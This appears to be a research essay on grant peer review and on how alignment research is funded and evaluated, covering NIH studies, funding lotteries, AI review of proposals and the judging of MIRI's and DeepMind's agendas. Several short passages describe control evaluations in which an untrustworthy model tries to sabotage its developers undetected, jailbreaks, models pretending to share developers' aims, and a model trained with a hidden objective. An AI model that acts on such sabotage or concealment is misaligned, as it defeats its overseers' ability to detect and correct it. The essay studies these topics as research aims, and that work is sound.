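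*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reached a less favourable conclusion. It reanalysed the 102,740 grants with percentiles of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within that range, the percentile explained about 1 percent of the variation in citations. Given one grant from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, choosing the one with the better score identifies the more cited grant about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 17 percent produced no citations.

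The two results are compatible. In Fang and colleagues' data, each one-point improvement in percentile score goes with nearly ten more citations on average, so a grant at the 1st percentile should receive about 180 more on average than one at the 20th. That is a large difference, since the average grant in the full set received 291. But citations vary so widely among grants with the same score that the score is almost useless for predicting how many any one grant will receive. Scores can still help an agency that makes thousands of awards, because errors on individual grants tend to average out, but an agency that commissions one review of one field has no other decisions to average it with.

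Citations are also an imperfect measure of the value of research. The scientists who score the applications belong to the community that later cites the papers, so a mistake that the whole community shares would not show up in either study.

### How far reviewers agree

Reviewers' predictions are weak partly because reviewers of the same application often disagree. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the NIH's review procedure with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. They found no agreement about quality, and the outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on what it proposed. But all 25 applications had eventually won funding, so the reviewers were comparing only good proposals.

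*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, September 2026) is a much larger study that includes rejected applications. It analysed the 89,284 reviews that met its criteria, out of 134,991 collected from four Norwegian funders. It measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications rather than from reviewers or chance. The reliability of a single review was between 0.18 and 0.29, depending on the funder. A common threshold for good reliability is 0.75.

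Averaging several independent reviews cancels some of the noise, and a standard formula gives the reliability of the average.

| Independent reviewers | If one review has reliability 0.18 | If one review has reliability 0.29 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 7 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| 14 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

Lighthill was one reviewer, while ALPAC had seven members. Nobody has measured the reliability of reviews of whole fields, so the table gives only a rough idea of the advantage of having seven reviewers instead of one. ALPAC's members also discussed the question together, which makes their opinions less independent than the formula assumes.

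Hesselberg and colleagues expected specialists chosen for their knowledge of the topic to agree more than general panel members did. Instead, the specialists disagreed more, by about 15 percent of the average. Choosing reviewers more carefully might not help much, since some applications simply divide people and the lasting habits of individual reviewers accounted for only 3 percent of the variation in disagreement. The specialists may have disagreed more because they noticed more, but the Norwegian data do not show which reviewers turned out to be right.

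Reviewers agree more easily on which proposals are weak than on which are strong. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding in 81 to 82 percent of the poorer cases, but in only 33 to 35 percent of the best ones. Part of this gap arises because two inconsistent reviewers will rarely place the same application above the funding line when each places few there.

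*Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* found no link between reviewer disagreement and citations among 227 funded applications to the American Institute of Biological Sciences, most of them scored by about ten reviewers. This gives funders no evidence that disagreement marks a risky idea with a large possible return. Only 11 percent of all applications won funding, though, so the sample would have included few that badly split their panels.

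### Closeness to the topic and novelty

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment on how a reviewer's expertise affects the score they give. An American medical school invited short proposals for research on hormone-related diseases and received 150. Each of 142 accomplished researchers, from inside and outside the subject, scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10, for a total of 2,130 scores. Reviewers did not know who had written the proposals or who else was judging them.

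The team measured closeness by comparing the subject keywords of each proposal with those of the reviewer's own papers. The closest reviewers scored a proposal about one point lower than the most distant ones did. If only the closest reviewers' scores had counted, the average proposal would have moved by more than 30 places in the ranking. The most likely explanation is that specialists notice more faults. Other scientists can usually see a proposal's merits, but they tend to miss technical difficulties they haven't met in their own work.

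The team measured novelty as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. The most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel ones. Moderate novelty helped, and nearly all of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth. The team could not assign novelty at random, and this part of the analysis used only 689 scores, from proposals written within the university. Very unusual proposals may also really be worse on average, since the experiment did not measure what the research later achieved.

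Reviewers on real committees also have interests of their own. In *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), Danielle Li examined almost 100,000 NIH applications, both funded and rejected. She treated a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Permanent committee members carry more weight than temporary ones, so Li compared applicants who had been cited by the same number of members but by different numbers of permanent members.

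Each additional permanent committee member whose work was related to the applicant's raised the chance of funding by 3.1 percent, the same effect as improving the application's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation. These reviewers were biased, but they were also better at telling strong work from weak work in their own area. Li estimated that if committees had ignored such ties, the research they funded would have been 2 to 3 percent worse, measured by later papers and citations. The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2017), concludes more cautiously that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias.

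Boudreau and colleagues found that specialists were harsher towards work close to their own, while Li found that they were more generous. Boudreau and colleagues hid the authors' names and measured how close the work was to the reviewer's topic, whereas Li's reviewers knew whose application they were reading and had often cited that person. Reviewers seem to be stricter when they know a subject well and more generous when they have a stake in its success. Which effect is stronger probably depends on what they stand to gain.

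### The missing rejections

Most studies that test reviewers' predictions, including those by Li and Agha and by Fang and colleagues, can follow only funded work. Suppose a funder supports 200 of 1,000 proposals and 60 of the 200 succeed. The other 800 might have produced 20 more successes or 200, and the funder's records would look the same. These studies can therefore detect when reviewers supported weak proposals but reveal little about whether they rejected good ones.

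Li and Agha argued that the NIH probably does not systematically reject the best work, because better scores went with better results across most of the range of grants they studied. This argument extends the trend to rejected applications, which were not in their data. About 1 percent of the grants had percentiles worse than 50, and the NIH had funded them as exceptions. Among these, research with worse scores earned more citations. Li and Agha concluded that officials had identified good applications that the review committees had underrated.

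In her other study, Li estimated the quality of rejected applications by using papers that the applicants published soon afterwards on the same subject. This worked because the NIH demands so many preliminary results that applicants often propose research they have nearly finished. The method would fail in an immature field, where an unfunded idea usually produces no papers to count.

In 1980 Mario Capecchi of the University of Utah asked the NIH to support three projects. The reviewers liked two but thought the third, a way to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working, and advised him to drop it. Capecchi spent most of his grant on it anyway. When he applied for renewal in 1984, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice," and the work later won him a share of a Nobel Prize. Their mistake came to light only because they did not control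 how he spent the money. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) use this story to introduce their study, *Incentives and Creativity*, but acknowledge that it may not be typical.

### Funding people for longer

Azoulay and colleagues compared two ways of funding biologists. A standard NIH grant supports a defined project for three to five years, and a failed project makes renewal difficult. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity, appoints a scientist for about five years, usually renews the appointment at least once, and lets the scientist change direction. Scientists whose appointments end receive two more years of funding.

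The study followed 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995, and compared them with a group drawn from 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, most of whom relied on NIH funding. With the comparison weighted towards similar people, the institute's scientists published 39 percent more papers and 96 percent more papers in the most cited 1 percent. They also published 35 percent more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. The increase in both successes and failures suggests that they took greater risks.

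When these scientists did apply to the NIH between 2003 and 2008, its review committees gave them worse scores than they gave the comparison group. This is consistent with the novelty penalty in Boudreau and colleagues' experiment, although the scores may be worse only because scientists with other funding put less effort into their applications.

The institute did not choose its scientists at random, so it may simply have been good at recognising people who would have done well anyway. It also gave them generous budgets and prestige, and the study cannot fully separate the effects of these from the effect of its patience. The institute picked biologists who had already produced an important result independently of their teachers, and a funder may find few such people in a new field.

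### Drawing lots

If reviewers can recognise sound proposals but not rank them, a funder could draw lots among the sound ones. Fang and colleagues suggested this for the top 20 percent of NIH applications. A partial lottery also helps with the missing data on rejected proposals, because the proposals that lose the draw are as good on average as those that win and can serve as a fair comparison.

New Zealand's Health Research Council began such a scheme in 2013. In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues used it as a randomised trial, following 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. The trial was far too small to show whether winning had increased output. If citations vary as much as they did for Li and Agha's grants, a trial would need about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent difference.

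The Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas programme, which began in 2019, has produced clearer results. It gives €50,000 to €175,000 for up to two years to research with a real chance of failure. Its board screens anonymous proposals, an international jury decides which ones are good enough, and a lottery picks the winners from those. Vingre's *Funding high-risk research* describes an evaluation by the consultancy Technopolis, which found that the programme's choices depended less on applicants' past citations than those of the fund's ordinary grants, and that later citations varied more. About a quarter of the winners said their projects had not met their original aims. These results can't all be credited to the lottery, because the programme also hides applicants' names and asks for risky ideas.

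The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, now awards grants of up to £10,000 by lottery among applications that meet its quality threshold. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reported that more scholars from ethnic minorities were applying and winning. That is evidence about fairness and who feels encouraged to apply, but it doesn't show whether the research is better.

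### Review by AI

Artificial intelligence has worsened the shortage of reviewers but may also relieve it. In 2026, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, announced eight changes to its assessment in response to falling success rates (Salmon, 2026, *The challenges of grant assessment reform*). As one of these changes, UKRI is testing AI-assisted assessment on past applications before using it on live ones.

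Another funder, CRANE, had already used AI to reject half the applications to a cybersecurity call before any person had read them, as Times Higher Education reported in September in *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). Ten days later, CRANE agreed to look again at every application. According to *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026), the Spanish foundation La Caixa has a safer procedure, in which models pick out the proposals least likely to succeed and people quickly check those before any are rejected.

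Most tests of AI reviewers measure how closely their scores match human ones. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* compares AI and human scores for 2,267 British applications. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) uses Swedish medical applications from the 1990s, which Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold had obtained to show that reviewers favoured men and people they knew. The models were weaker than the experts, but perhaps good enough for a first sorting. Human scores are a poor target, however, because two people reading the same proposal often disagree. *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (2026) describes a test that avoids this problem by damaging proposals on purpose and checking whether the models notice. This test can show whether a model finds faults, but not whether it recognises a good idea.

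*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) found that AI reviews of journal articles were better than reviews by well-paid experts on every measure tested. Reviewers of an article can check its reasoning against its results, but reviewers of a proposal have no results yet and must forecast its value.

### From single proposals to a whole field

Some of this evidence probably applies to reviews of whole fields. Experts who give inconsistent answers about a six-page proposal are unlikely to be more consistent about twenty-five years of research in several countries. Their preference for familiar work should also matter, because most proposals in an immature field are unfamiliar. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, describe a researcher studying how AI news services treat a little-spoken language. With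 no dataset, measure or partner, the project will look less feasible than one on English. If panels keep choosing projects that already have these resources, research on the little-spoken language will continue to lack them.

Reviewers of proposals have an easier task than Lighthill did. They rank applications against one another, and the budget decides how many succeed. Lighthill had to judge whether a field deserved support, with no other field to compare it with. Researchers also have fewer places to try again when a country's main funder mistakenly turns against their whole field. Li notes that a rejected NIH applicant could resubmit twice, although Boudreau and colleagues cite evidence that scientists abandon between a third and a half of rejected proposals.

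Insiders also have a stronger interest in a favourable verdict when their whole field is under review, because every specialist in it gains. On an ordinary panel, a specialist who praises a poor application takes money from a colleague's better one. Li's finding that expertise slightly outweighs bias therefore gives little reassurance to an agency that appoints only insiders to review a field, and it is unsurprising that Bromley complained about surveys written by enthusiasts.

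Lighthill's preference for practical research and the SRC's guidance explain his severity better than his being an outsider does, since the outsiders in Boudreau and colleagues' experiment were more generous than the specialists. His lack of detailed knowledge did make his survey less accurate, for example about why chess programs lost. Specialists could have corrected such errors in a draft, but the SRC printed their objections beside the finished survey.

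The evidence gives more support to ALPAC's choice of members. Hays and Oettinger knew how translation programs worked and no longer depended on grants to build them, so they brought expertise without the usual interest in continued funding. They may have been biased in the other direction, because a hopeful forecast would have implied that they had given up too soon. None of these studies measures the bias of people who have left a field. The committee also heard from researchers who were still building programs and could offer a contrary opinion. Someone with no expertise in translation could have caught some of its worst errors, such as assuming 175 readers for texts that one analyst would read.

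## How alignment research is funded and judged now

Most of the money for alignment research outside the AI companies comes from private donors. The largest by far is Coefficient Giving, an American philanthropic organisation called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. It committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and the recruitment and training of researchers. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it is on track to pass $1 billion in 2026 and committed $352 million in August alone. For comparison, the American government spent $20 million on machine translation before the ALPAC report, or roughly $200 million in today's prices.

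### The Alignment Project

Britain has the best-documented government programme. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million from governments, charities and companies. More backers joined later, and UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the total at £27 million. Companies that build AI systems are helping to pay for this outside research on how to control them. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also backers. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains the company's grant by arguing that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe.

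UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) describes how the institute chose proposals. Researchers submitted short expressions of interest by 10 September 2025, and institute staff called research sponsors judged them. The sponsors then spent about three weeks helping shortlisted applicants write full proposals. A separate panel assessed the proposals, and a selection board made the decisions. The institute kept sponsors off the panel so that they could not argue for proposals they had helped write.

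A proposal had to pass all five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and capacity. Actionability meant clear, tangible results that somebody could use, and capacity meant the team's ability to do the work. A brilliant idea therefore could not make up for doubtful feasibility, as it can under a scheme like Bromley's, which adds up scores. The institute said it had no preference between theory and experiment, or between quick results and distant ones, but it warned that applicants who could not show relevant past work were less likely to succeed.

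More than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101, and the project funded 60, with an average of about £450,000 each. The institute's own researchers rejected about seven in eight applications on the basis of short forms, so the independent panel saw only proposals that those researchers had chosen and helped to improve. The timetable allowed eight days between the deadline and the shortlist. Some applications presumably came in earlier, but the reviewers can't have spent long on each. Rejected applicants received no individual feedback.

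The funded projects vary widely. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules, incentives and a designed memory could shape an AI system's behaviour. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose outcomes should follow a known probability distribution, which might make a model's behaviour easier to predict. These projects share few assumptions, so the failure of one would be little evidence about the others.

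The institute recommended that projects last from 6 to 24 months. It normally pays monthly in arrears, after the team has reported on its milestones, and it requires a final report. Unless a team has a good reason for not finishing, the funders may stop paying or ask for some of the money back. These terms protect public money, but the Howard Hughes Medical Institute is a far more patient funder.

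The institute originally said that a second round would open in summer 2026. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says that applications are closed and that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. Existing grant holders can ask for more money but are not guaranteed to get it.

### Coefficient Giving's research areas

Coefficient's most detailed public statement of what it wants to fund is Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), which offered about $40 million over five months for work in 21 areas. The funder marked eight as favourites, including attempts to catch a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. It set a high bar for three others: new model designs that are easier to understand, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to aligning systems far more capable than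 people.

The funder wrote that the list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew. It also wrote that it was far from confident that any existing technique would keep working on AI far beyond human level, which is hard to reconcile with a high bar for new approaches. A high bar is still defensible, because most proposals for an entirely new approach are probably weak and evaluators cannot easily pick out the good ones. But Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers already tend to mark down the most novel proposals, and a high bar adds to that penalty.

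A companion guide, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), gives eligibility tests for each area. The tests are unusually concrete:

- **Control evaluations** ask whether an untrustworthy model could sabotage its developers without getting caught. A proposal needs realistic, valuable tasks that give the model a chance to do harm, a "blue team" that designs the safeguards, and a "red team" that writes the model's plan of attack.
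- **Unlearning** means removing dangerous knowledge from a model. The method must work even against an attacker who can read and alter all the model's internal numbers. The funder notes that existing methods fail this test.
- **Jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment** covers inputs that make a model break its developers' rules. The model must pursue a forbidden goal competently. Blunders do not count, because the funder expects them to disappear as models improve.

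A specialist can check a proposal against such tests more easily than against a word like "innovation". These tests show whether a team is asking the question the funder cares about, but not whether the team will answer it.

Applicants first submitted 300 words and could expect a reply within two weeks. Small grants usually required only some further information and a short video call. Larger requests led to more discussion, and the funder aimed to decide within about two months of receiving a full proposal. Grants ranged from $50,000 to $5 million, and single projects typically lasted six months to two years.

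Julian Hazell, who spent two and a half years as a grantmaker on Coefficient's AI governance team, describes in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026) how staff investigate a proposal and write a recommendation for senior colleagues. They can also change the proposal's budget or length, or make the second half of the money depend on milestones. Grantmakers also design projects themselves and look for people to run them. MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, which describes placements with the technical safety team, mentions write-ups of such ideas that assess their importance, neglectedness and tractability, using interviews with outside experts. A grantmaker who helped invent a project has a stake in it, which is the problem AISI tried to avoid by keeping sponsors off its panel.

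Coefficient made its largest technical safety grant in July 2026, when it promised $160 million to Resolution, a non-profit organisation that was about a month old. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) quotes Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, on the grant's size. Resolution wants to develop theory that would justify more confidence in alignment, with AI systems doing part of the reasoning. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. ALPAC took sixteen months from its first meeting to submit its report. Resolution argues for haste on the grounds that AI far beyond human ability may arrive within a few years, so a slow and careful review could finish too late to matter.

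The grant has a base of $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on Resolution's success in hiring and its need for computing power. These conditions will track the organisation's growth, not whether its theory works. The theory is hard to judge because Resolution would also count evidence of why alignment is difficult as a useful result. That is a fair scientific aim, but it means a disappointing result could not easily count against the project.

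### Smaller funds and company programmes

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) describes how it judges applications in *Our grantmaking process*. Its managers consider a project's theory of change (how the work would reduce the risk), the applicants' record, what extra money would achieve, and what other funders could learn from the result. They accept a high risk of failure if success would be very valuable, and they try to screen out work that could do harm, for instance by speeding up AI development. One manager writes an assessment and scores the application from −5 to +5. Other managers read the application and the assessment before adding their scores, and the fund approves the grant if the average passes a threshold of about 2.5 to 3. Because the other managers have read the first opinion, their scores are not independent, which makes the average less reliable.

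The Long-Term Future Fund gives $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals, independent researchers and new projects, though *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* warns that the fund is in transition and may pay late. EA Funds has announced a Transformative AI Fund for early-stage work, and expects most of its grants to produce little and a few to justify the rest. The Cooperative AI Foundation supports research on cooperation involving AI systems. Its *Assessment Criteria* lists five criteria, including neglectedness, meaning how likely it is that very similar work would soon happen anyway.

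AISI also runs a Challenge Fund for AI safety and security, with grants of £50,000 to £200,000. The institute says in *Grants* that it wants research that would not otherwise take place. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, offered funding in two ranges, up to $1 million and from $1 million to more than $5 million, for projects lasting one to three years, according to *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*. AI companies often give access to their products instead of cash. Thinking Machines offers up to $50,000 in credits for its model-training service, for safety research on models whose weights anyone can download (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). Credits are useful to a team that already has money for salaries, but they steer the research towards questions that the product can answer.

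| Programme | Who decides | Criteria | Size and length | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Institute staff shortlist, a separate panel advises, a board decides | Relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and capacity, with a pass needed on each | £50,000 to £1 million; 6 to 24 months recommended | Monthly payment after milestone reports; final report |
| AISI Challenge Fund | The institute, in two stages | Fit with the institute's work; would not otherwise happen | £50,000 to £200,000 | Monthly payment after milestone reports; regular meetings |
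| Coefficient Giving's 2025 call | Programme staff recommend, senior staff approve | Fit with 21 areas and the tests for each | $50,000 to $5 million; projects of 6 months to 2 years | Staff can tie later payments to milestones |
| ARM Fund | Fund managers, by average score | Theory of change, record, value of extra money, possible harm and others | Set for each grant | None described in its published process |

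### The complaint about informal judgement

Rejected applicants have complained that AI safety funders decide by intuition. The most detailed complaints date from 2025 and concern grants for AI policy more than technical research. The critics say the big funders publish general considerations without points or weights and reject people in a few polite sentences, so nobody can check whether a decision followed from the funder's aims. They contrast this with public grants for homeless shelters, where the agency publishes a points system in advance and the scores afterwards. They also say that almost none of the grantmakers had worked for a funder outside the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. They argue that experience on the job cannot make up for this, because nobody can see which grants made a catastrophe less likely.

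Some grantmakers have replied that applicants would chase whatever the points measured, for example by holding many useless meetings with officials, and that nobody can estimate the benefits of such work well enough for numbers to help. One fund prefers its managers to have different principles. The critics answer that a points system can measure the quality of meetings as well as their number, and that a funder can still overrule the total if it writes down why.

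Hazell's account adds a practical reason, a shortage of grantmakers. In March 2026 Hazell estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. If they direct $1 billion a year, each is responsible for $17 million to $33 million on average. At Coefficient, Hazell regularly saw proposals that seemed good enough to fund get rejected or wait too long because no one had time to assess them properly. Hazell was moving to another funder and encouraging people to become grantmakers, which could bias the account, but an insider has little to gain from admitting that good proposals were lost.

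The complaint is about half right. Most of these funders have written criteria, and Coefficient's technical tests are more specific than many public agencies' criteria. But applicants usually can't see any record of how their proposals did on each criterion. AISI also gave no feedback with its rejections, so formal criteria alone would not fix this. A points system would not necessarily produce better choices either, since NIH reviewers score applications on standard criteria and still disagree. Its main benefit would be that someone could later compare the scores with the results.

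Hazell's best example of a successful grant shows how hard such a comparison can be. In 2019 the funder gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. MATS had five fellows in its first cohort and now trains around 100 at a time. It reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. No points system would have scored the project's record highly in 2019. But the funder picked this example after it had succeeded, and says much less about the small grants that failed.

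### A foundation judges a theory

In 2016 Open Philanthropy reviewed the research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. MIRI's researchers wanted a mathematical account of how an ideal reasoner should think and act. They called this work agent foundations, and expected that people would need it before they could trust very capable machines. One problem they studied was how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not had time to prove.

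The funder asked its advisers and several academics to assess five recent results that MIRI had put forward. The reviewers were mostly unimpressed. The funder compared the combined output to one to three years' work by a bright graduate student with no supervisor, and doubted that the approach would improve safety as much as the alternatives. Its advisers thought the theory least likely to help if powerful AI came soon and from deep learning, the training of large neural networks. The funder gave MIRI $500,000 anyway, a third of the yearly sum it had considered. Its main reasons were that it might be wrong about a subject few people were qualified to judge, and that MIRI had drawn attention to the alignment problem early.

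In July 2017 Daniel Dewey, who worked on the review, published his own doubts. He thought the theory would probably not apply to real systems, and that it had won fewer supporters among AI researchers than he would have expected if it were on the right track. Yet that October the funder gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. A leading machine learning researcher had written a very favourable review of logical induction, one of the five results.

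Logical induction treats each mathematical statement as a bet that pays $1 if the statement is true. An algorithm sets the price of each bet, which serves as the statement's probability. MIRI's researchers proved that an algorithm can set prices so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. The prices therefore come to reflect mathematical patterns before anyone has proved them. The algorithm is far too slow to use, but the theorem shows that good reasoning of this kind is possible in principle.

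Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of MIRI's research on balance, and argued only that there was now a stronger case that it had a small chance of being very valuable. This was reasonable for a funder with a growing budget, but it also shows how much can depend on one reader's opinion. In 2020 Open Philanthropy and another donor gave MIRI a further $7.7 million over two years.

MIRI judged its own research more harshly. In 2018 it announced that it had started new lines of research and would keep most of the results private. In December 2020 it reported that this work had largely failed, in the sense that its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, no longer had enough hope in it. In January 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research, arguing that alignment research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time unless developers stopped building more powerful AI. The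 agent foundations team left later that year.

These later events only partly support the 2016 reviewers' judgment. The work that MIRI declared a failure in 2020 was newer than what the reviewers had read, and because it was secret, no outsider could assess it. By 2024 MIRI was pessimistic about everyone's alignment research, including the approaches the reviewers had preferred. The advisers' doubts about relevance have held up better, because powerful AI came from deep learning and developers have made little use of MIRI's theorems.

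### A company tests its own tool

The AI laboratory Google DeepMind judged one of its own research agendas. A language model processes each word as a list of thousands of numbers, called its activations. Researchers want to identify concepts, such as "this request is dangerous", from these numbers, but the model seems to represent many more concepts than there are numbers in the list, so each number helps represent many concepts.

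A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to untangle them. It rewrites a list of activations *x* as a sum:

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a fixed pattern of activations, which researchers hope corresponds to one concept, and each *f* is how strongly that pattern is present. The constant *b* is the same for every input. There may be tens of thousands of patterns or more. In the simplest version, training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the *f*s. The penalty pushes most of the *f*s to zero, so only a few patterns are used to reconstruct the activations for any given word. Researchers then name a pattern after looking at the texts that activate it.

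By 2024 this was the most popular method in the field, and DeepMind had released hundreds of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma models. It was still unclear whether the patterns helped anyone do a useful job better. In March 2025 DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, published the result of a direct test on detecting harmful requests, including disguised ones of a kind not found in the training examples.

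The rival method was a linear probe, one of the simplest tools in machine learning. It flags a request if a weighted sum of the activations is high enough. The probe was almost perfect, even on unfamiliar requests. A detector based on a single pattern from the autoencoder could not fit even the training examples. A detector that combined about twenty patterns did well on familiar requests but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

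The team then found a likely reason. Linear probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, instead of the activations themselves, also did worse on unfamiliar requests. The autoencoder was apparently discarding information that the task needed. The team lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders, though it still thought they were useful for exploring a model or finding faults in a dataset.

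Earlier that year AxBench, a Stanford-led benchmark, had similarly found that simple instructions in the prompt steered models better than sparse autoencoders did. In its call, also from early 2025, Open Philanthropy asked for methods of finding features that went beyond sparse autoencoders, and noted that interpretability methods had rarely beaten simpler ones that don't look inside the model.

The replies mostly accepted the results but disputed their scope. Kenny Peng and colleagues argued in June 2025 that sparse autoencoders are poor at acting on known concepts but good at discovering unknown ones. A linear probe for harmful requests needs labelled examples of them, so someone must already know what to look for. Dana Arad and colleagues reported that steering with sparse autoencoders improved two- to threefold when researchers selected the patterns by their effect on the model's output,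 which suggests that some earlier comparisons had used the tool badly.

Anthropic kept investing in the method. Two weeks before DeepMind published its results, Anthropic researchers published an experiment in which they trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, with sparse autoencoders among their tools. The fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, failed. The successful teams could also search the training data, so the experiment does not show that they needed the autoencoders. The day after DeepMind's announcement, Anthropic published studies that used a related method to trace individual steps in a model's reasoning, such as choosing a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it.

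In December 2025, DeepMind's team explained that it had moved from trying to understand networks completely to solving practical safety problems and checking its progress on measurable tasks. That month it also released a larger set of sparse autoencoders and related tools for newer Gemma models, so it had not abandoned the method.

This judgement was better founded than Lighthill's. The reviewers knew the method well, had invested years in it and had good reason to want it to succeed. They compared it with an alternative on the same task and published enough for others to dispute their conclusion. They also limited the decision to their own team's work, so Anthropic and university groups could continue and show whether the reviewers had been wrong. The main weakness was that they tested a tool for finding concepts mostly on a concept they had already found.

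### No government verdict on the field

No government appears to have commissioned a review of whether alignment research as a field deserves support. The closest official document is the *International AI Safety Report*, which a group of experts led by Bengio published in January 2025 and again in February 2026 with the backing of about thirty countries. It summarises the evidence on what AI systems can do, what could go wrong and how well safeguards work. By design it makes no policy recommendations, and it does not cover which research governments should fund. AISI has published its research priorities, but it carries out and funds alignment research itself, so it is not an outside judge.

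A hostile review would also have less power than it had in 1966 or 1973, when the bodies that commissioned the reviews were the main funders of the work. In a single month, Coefficient committed nearly ten times the Alignment Project's £27 million (about $36 million), although its total also covers security and training. A change of mind at Coefficient would therefore hurt independent alignment research far more than a critical report to a government. Resolution expects a great deal of new money from the charitable foundation linked to OpenAI and from donors enriched by Anthropic's stock market listing. This would make the field less dependent on one funder's judgement.

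## How to judge an early-stage alignment agenda

Anyone judging an alignment agenda faces the same questions as ALPAC and Lighthill: how good the results are now, how much people need them, and what more research would bring. All three questions are harder to answer for alignment than they were for translation.

### Why alignment is harder to judge than translation

In the 1960s, researchers could test a machine translation by giving it to engineers and counting how many questions they answered correctly. Nobody can run a similar test on a method for controlling AI far more capable than today's, because no such AI exists. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that waiting for it would not solve the problem either. Researchers cannot safely put a powerful system where it could do serious harm just to see whether it does. They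 have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models deliberately made to misbehave, and then judge how far the results carry over. In most sciences, a mistaken judgement shows up when work that builds on it fails, but in alignment a company might release a dangerous system before anyone notices the mistake.

This difficulty is smaller for faults that current models already have. Users notice when a model flatters them or makes up a fact, and there are public tests for both.

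Alignment also has no market price, whereas ALPAC's cost formula, whatever its errors, used real prices. Companies pay for some alignment work, since a model that ignores instructions is hard to sell, but they pay mostly for what customers notice. A method that stops a model from concealing its aims would have almost no market value until a model did some damage.

The time available for alignment research may also be short. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are quickly getting better at AI research and that their abilities are getting harder to measure. The research group Epoch AI built a test of AI models as researchers this year, and developers released stronger models before it could publish the results. A two-year grant can outlast the models it was meant to study. If time is short, funders have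 reason to decide quickly, and it counts against an agenda that it needs twenty years, unless AI speeds up the research.

### A procedure in seven steps

The order matters, because each step uses what the funder wrote down in the ones before it.

1. State the ground for support in one sentence. An agenda can deserve money because it should soon make AI systems safer, or because it would explain something that later work needs. The ground sets the standard, as practical benefit did for ALPAC. AISI's *Our priority research areas* gives two practical grounds that are specific enough to use: preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and designing systems that do not attempt them. "Reducing the risk from AI" is too broad, because every applicant can claim it. Theorists may also promise practical results because funders want them, so it helps to ask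 who would use the result and when.

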